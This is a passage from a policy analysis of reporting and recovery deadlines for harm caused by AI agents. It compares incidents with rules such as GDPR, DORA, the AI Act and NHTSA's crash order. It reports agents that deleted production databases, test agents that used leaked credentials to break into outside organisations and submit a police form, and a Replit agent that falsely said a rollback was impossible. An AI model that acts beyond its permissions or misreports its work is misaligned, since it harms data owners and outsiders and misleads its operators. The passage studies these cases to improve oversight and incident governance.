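A stored log shortens an incident only if someone looks at it in time, which the AI labs often failed to do with their transcripts. The ISO/IEC draft likewise states that the value of logs depends on having processes or tools to act on them.

People cannot read every record. The company with 1,000 sessions a day produces 200,000 call records daily. A person who checks one every ten seconds for eight hours gets through 2,880, so reading them all would take about 70 people. Software has to select the few that people should review, and simple rules would catch some of the worst cases. An operator could set up an alert for whenever an agent uses a token for a type of command that the token has never sent before, or contacts a server outside its task. The first rule would have flagged a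 domain-management token that was used to delete a volume. Staff would have received the alert within seconds of the deletion, when a soft delete could still be undone.

The State Department's 2023 alert was a rule of this kind. Without such rules, the delay depends on how often someone checks the logs, and keeping them for two years instead of six months would not shorten it.

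## Whether agent incidents need their own deadlines

Lawmakers could set deadlines specifically for damage caused by agents, or rely on rules that apply whatever the cause, as financial regulators do. The choice depends on which steps caused delays in actual incidents, and on whether an existing rule would have shortened those delays.

### The incidents side by side

The key message in this table is what the harmed party most needed to know. An operator needed to know whether its data could still be recovered, and an outsider needed to know that a particular company's agent had been in its systems.

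| Incident | Act to detection | Act to key message | Act to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Probably the same day | About a day or less; the user found out for himself | About a day or less |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Within an hour | About 90 minutes | About 23 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Minutes | More than 30 hours | 30 to 60 hours |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Under 5 days by the victim; 8 days by OpenAI | 9 days | Servers rebuilt within 5 days |
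| Earliest of Anthropic's first three break-ins, April 2026 | 85 to 114 days | At least 88 days | Not public |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in, January 2026 | More than 6 months | More than 6 months | Not public |
| Philadelphia police, July 2026 | 72 days | 81 days | Tip already in the spam folder |
| US State Department visa forms, May and August 2026 | Not public | 38 to 160 days | Not needed; staff had processed none |

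The nine-day figure for Hugging Face comes from OpenAI's technical report. According to the report, OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, a day before it disclosed the incident publicly.

None of these incidents involved a human attacker. In each one, someone already had records, such as a backup list or a test transcript, containing information that would have ended the harm sooner.

An operator whose agent deletes its data usually notices within the hour and knows whom to ask, then waits for an answer and for the data. An outsider harmed by someone else's agent often doesn't know that anything has happened, and its wait lasts until the operator checks what the agent did. Every outsider waited at least nine days, while the longest wait for deleted data was about two and a half days.

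### The rules side by side

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who is told | Duty to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contracts | Downtime, if the customer claims | None for restoring data | Nobody | No |
| GDPR | Awareness of a breach | 72 hours | Authority; people at high risk | Yes, but no number of hours |
| US state breach laws | Discovery | 30 days in California and New York | People whose data someone obtained | No |
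| SEC rule | Decision that the incident is material | 4 business days | Investors | No |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Authority; customers where appropriate | Backups and recovery plans, but no number of hours |
| DORA | Classification as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Regulator; clients whose money is at stake | The firm's own target |
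| Singapore's bank rules | Discovery | 1 hour | Regulator | Within 4 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness | 2 to 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | The company learns its model was involved | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | No |
| California, SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State office, or an authority such as the police | No |
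| New York, RAISE Act | The company determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | State office | No |
| US vehicle crash order | Any notice of a crash, even an unverified claim | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | Road-safety regulator | No |

Only Singapore sets a general recovery deadline in hours. No rule in the table requires an operator to notify an unrelated party whose system its agent has entered. Nearly all the reporting deadlines start only when somebody learns or decides something, so they put no limit on the 72 days before Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip.

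### The case for separate rules

Agents do damage very quickly. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and Abdelwahab adds that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, whereas a person would stop and ask for help. No report arrives within nine seconds, so the speed of agents is a better argument for safeguards set up beforehand, such as soft delete, than for shorter reporting deadlines.

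A second argument is that an operator's own agent usually has valid access, while several American rules apply to unauthorised access or acquisition. This leaves a legal gap when the agent deletes the operator's data. Lawmakers could close it by defining an incident by its result, as the GDPR does, without mentioning agents. A stranger's agent can also use real credentials, as OpenAI's agents did with credentials that belonged to users of Hugging Face and other services and were publicly available online. The law already treats such access as unauthorised, so the credentials mainly delay discovery by making the login look like the user's own.

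One fault can also harm many unrelated organisations. Anthropic's first three break-ins came from a single misconfiguration in tests it ran with the outside testing company Irregular. Six test runs reached three organisations, with four of the runs reaching the same one. If all three victims had detected and reported the intrusions, the authorities would have received reports of three apparently separate attacks. Similarly, suppose a faulty update to a coding agent deletes 500 databases, five at each of 100 hosts. No host would see anything unusual, but the agent's developer could see all 500 deletions. This is a good reason to require reports from developers as well as victims.

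The best argument for separate deadlines is that the party at fault often holds the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June, 14 days before the intrusion. Staff traced it to agents moving through the company's network, then decided the test could continue. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known about that alert. Rules that make the victim responsible for reporting cannot bring such evidence to light, however short their deadlines.

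### The case against

A new deadline would add to several existing ones. The bank with the corrupted ledger already reports under DORA and may also have to notify its data-protection authority. An agent law would require another report in the same hours, and might mainly give a third authority information that the other two already had. The EU's planned single entry point would reduce this extra work but not eliminate it.

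Early accounts are often wrong. Replit's agent wrongly said a rollback was impossible, Hugging Face guessed wrongly about which model had attacked it, and Anthropic withdrew some of its explanation after six weeks. The usual solution is to report in stages. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the European Commission at first asks only for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to the final report. The paper suggests that hard questions, such as how many users the incident harmed, might be optional at the start. Staged reports mostly solve the problem, provided that authorities don't punish a company for correcting an honest first guess.

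Which incidents a separate deadline would cover is hard to define, because a command looks the same to a host whether an agent or a script sent it. A host required to report "agent deletions" would have to ask every customer what had sent the command, and some would not know. Operators can usually tell whether it was an agent or a script, but many scripts now call a language model at one step, and lawmakers would have to decide whether those count as agents.

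Deadlines would burden small platforms proportionally more. If one in 10,000 of Railway's three million users lost a database to an agent each year, and each report took two hours, the 300 reports would take 600 hours, or about a third of one employee's working year. Railway, with 35 employees, could manage that. A duty to answer customers at any hour would be a much larger burden, since constant cover takes about five people.

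Finally, outcome-based rules such as DORA already apply whatever the cause of an incident. This is a convincing objection to special deadlines for restoring data, but not to deadlines that protect people outside the company, because the existing rules protect a company's own services and customers.

### A deadline for one technology: automated vehicles

The United States has had a reporting deadline for one kind of autonomous machine, self-driving vehicles, since 2021. An order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires the companies it names to report certain crashes. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road.

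NHTSA's deadlines for reporting crashes that involve automated driving or driver-assistance systems have become looser. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes an amendment that introduced a five-day limit for less serious crashes. Companies still had to report the most serious crashes, such as those causing deaths, within one day and send an update on the tenth day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report serious crashes. They must report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles by the 15th of the following month, and often don't have to report minor ones.

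Two features of the order would suit agents. First, a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so nobody has to prove that the system caused the crash. A similar rule for agents could count any incident that happened while an agent was using the credential. Second, the deadline starts when the company receives any information about a crash, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company has not verified it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the regulator wants reports while the evidence is fresh and investigates further where necessary.

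The reporting burden is moderate. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year from about 110 companies. Each takes about two hours of work, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. The annual total of 19,208 hours is 39% below the previous estimate, partly because companies no longer have to file monthly when they have nothing to report.

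NHTSA expects companies to update only 9% of the five-day reports on driver assistance and 4% of those on self-driving systems. Quick first reports apparently need few updates if the form asks for simple facts. They may still be incomplete, because companies must pass on new information they receive but do not have to look for it.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists several other problems with the data:

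- Some companies have labelled driver assistance as self-driving, or the reverse.
- Several reports can describe the same crash, and missing details can make them hard to match.
- Companies do not report how far their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.
- Manufacturers whose cars send back little data may never hear about a crash.

The last problem makes careful companies look worse, because a manufacturer with good data reports more crashes than one with poor data, even if its cars are no more dangerous. The same would happen to an AI lab that searched its transcripts thoroughly. The public files also give dates only by month, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a company met the five-day limit. The European Commission's form for AI incidents has separate fields for when an incident started and when someone detected it, which would at least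 show regulators the delay.

NHTSA says the reports have informed numerous investigations, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The order shows that a reporting rule for one technology can run for five years and become cheaper. However, NHTSA is assessing its own programme, and its assessment does not show that the deadlines prevented crashes.

However, copying the order for agents would have done little for the outsiders in the first table. A car crash causes visible damage, and somebody usually complains. The Philadelphia police and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so no complaint would have triggered the deadline.

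### A deadline for saying whether data survives

Crane's demand for published recovery SLAs comes closest to this design, although he did not specify a number of hours. If platforms had been required to say within two hours of a customer's request whether any copy of the data survived and how old it was, PocketOS would have had its answer on Friday, at least 28 hours sooner. Grigorev would have gained little time, because AWS answered him within 40 minutes, but he would not have had to buy better support first. The design would have changed nothing for the outsiders.

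A short deadline could lead platforms to give quick wrong answers. For example, a Railway employee told antjanlaban that the deleted volume was gone for good, and that reply would have met a two-hour deadline. Wrongly telling a customer that data can't be recovered can be worse than not replying, because the customer may stop asking. The rule should therefore let the platform reply that it does not know yet, but require a final answer about all copies, including its internal disaster copies, within 24 hours. Even under the 24-hour deadline, PocketOS would have had an answer at least six hours sooner than it did.

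For a small host, staffing is the main obstacle. Software could handle most of this work by showing each customer which internal copies exist and when the host made them, so customers would not need an employee to confirm at midnight that last night's copy survives.

### A minimum delay before permanent deletion

Railway adopted this design voluntarily when it extended its 48-hour soft delete to the API. Some programmers had argued that all providers should hold deletions for at least a few hours. With such a delay, PocketOS would have waited minutes instead of between 30 and 60 hours, and the customer antjanlaban could have undone the same mistake 11 days earlier.

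DataTalks.Club would also have recovered faster if Grigorev's automated snapshots had survived the deletion. He could have built a new database from them in 20 to 30 minutes and avoided most of the 21 hours he spent waiting for AWS, though he would still have had to rebuild the servers.

The delay would not have helped Lemkin or the science-teaching business on Railway, because their losses happened inside databases. It also would not have helped the company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted, if that break-in happened in April, because no practical delay lasts 88 days.

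A week's delay before deletion would be better than 48 hours because it covers a long weekend. For a database that costs $30 a month to store, the longer delay would add only about $5. Some customers need data deleted quickly, for example after storing medical records in the wrong place. The GDPR normally gives a company a month to act on a person's erasure request, so a week's delay is usually compatible with it. For urgent cases, a platform could allow immediate deletion after a person confirms it with a second login step that no API token can complete.

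Neither design requires anyone to identify an agent. Both would protect customers just as well against a careless employee, which is a reason to write them as general rules for platforms.

### A duty to tell outsiders directly

A law could require every operator to notify the owners of affected services, as OpenAI has promised to do, and set a deadline such as 72 hours after discovery.

On its own, the duty would have changed little. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic sent its July notices on the third day. The Philadelphia police would have been notified after 75 days instead of 81. The victims of the January break-in might have been notified up to about five weeks sooner, depending on when Anthropic told them. The duty would have mattered more for people who may have received no notice, such as the owners of the other 14 systems that ran Claude's malicious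 package.

The law would also have to say who forwards the notice. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents reached a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company. Each company in the chain should have to forward the notice, because a company that suffered no harm itself might otherwise not pass it on.

Staying silent also carries risks for operators, though they may object that a notice invites a lawsuit. Hugging Face had already reported an unknown intruder to the police when OpenAI came forward. Afterward, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

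This duty could apply to anyone who discovers that software or staff under their control have entered or altered a stranger's system without permission, so it need not be specific to agents either.

### A duty to review logs at set intervals

A review deadline addresses the largest delays in the first table. The longest wait is the time between reviews plus the time allowed for notice. With a weekly review and 72 hours for notice, an outsider would wait at most ten days. If harmful acts were equally likely on any day, the average wait would be at most six and a half days.

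| Review | Longest wait | Minimum saving for the Philadelphia police | Minimum saving for the earliest April break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4 days | 77 days | 84 days |
| Weekly | 10 days | 71 days | 78 days |
| Every 30 days | 33 days | 48 days | 55 days |
| Every 182 days | 185 days | None guaranteed | None guaranteed |

These figures assume that the review is instant and catches everything. For Hugging Face, a weekly review would not have guaranteed notice any sooner than the nine days it took. With a daily review, the notice would have come by 15 July, a day before the company publicly described an unknown attacker. Earlier notice might not have helped stop the attack, which Hugging Face ended on its own two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

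Reviews can miss problems. Anthropic's first search overlooked the January break-in, and OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and still let the test run. A rule that specified only the interval would reward companies for quick, shallow checks, so the rule should also specify the question reviewers must answer. "Did the agent contact or change anything outside its permitted list?" is much easier to answer consistently than "Did the agent behave dangerously?" A reviewer answering the first question would have flagged the police form, but one answering the second could easily have passed over it, since Anthropic's instructions had not barred the model from submitting forms.

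The duty would be excessive for a bakery whose agent answers emails. It makes most sense for labs that test models with reduced safeguards, and for large operators whose agents can reach systems they do not own. These companies would also have to keep logs, since otherwise they could avoid bad findings by recording less. Ezell and colleagues want governments to require companies to keep and share incident data, which would prevent this.

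Of the five designs, this one has the strongest case for applying only to agents. The owner of an ordinary script can usually list the systems it will touch, because the script does only what somebody wrote into it. An agent chooses its own steps, so its operator may have to read the log to learn which systems it touched.

### Protected reporting on the aviation model

Aviation regulators want to hear about mistakes before they cause accidents, so they limit the punishment for people who report them. Under the EU's Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers, air-traffic controllers and some other staff must report listed safety events within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to pass the report to the authority. Staff can report other events voluntarily. Under a principle called *just culture*, staff are not punished for honest mistakes, but this protection excludes wilful misconduct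 and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

The United States also separates the agency that collects aviation safety reports from the regulator that imposes penalties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which the space agency NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations if the person reported within ten days.

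Several researchers want something similar for AI. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest the EU regulation as a model for Article 73. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate AI incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators.

With protected reporting, an OpenAI employee worried by the June alert could have sent a confidential report two weeks before the intrusion. If an independent body had then warned other labs, Anthropic might have started its review up to 26 days sooner. Both steps are speculative, since the staff who saw the alert did not think it serious enough to stop the test. Protected reporting would not directly have brought forward any notice in the first table.

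The model would also cover near misses, which NHTSA and the UK's financial regulators leave out. But more reports might not have helped PocketOS, because some of Railway's staff already knew that API deletions were permanent.

Two differences between aviation and AI weaken the analogy. A pilot can lose a licence, so immunity matters a great deal, while an AI lab currently risks few penalties that a regulator could waive. Reports are also harder to anonymise when only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A report of an agent that escaped a test and entered a site for sharing AI models would have identified OpenAI to most of the industry.

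Confidentiality also conflicts with a victim's need to know whose agent entered its systems, so protected reports could supplement direct notice to the victim but should not replace it. Reporting should protect an operator from regulatory penalties for honest mistakes, but not from the victim's claim for compensation. Otherwise, an operator could avoid paying for the damage by reporting it promptly.
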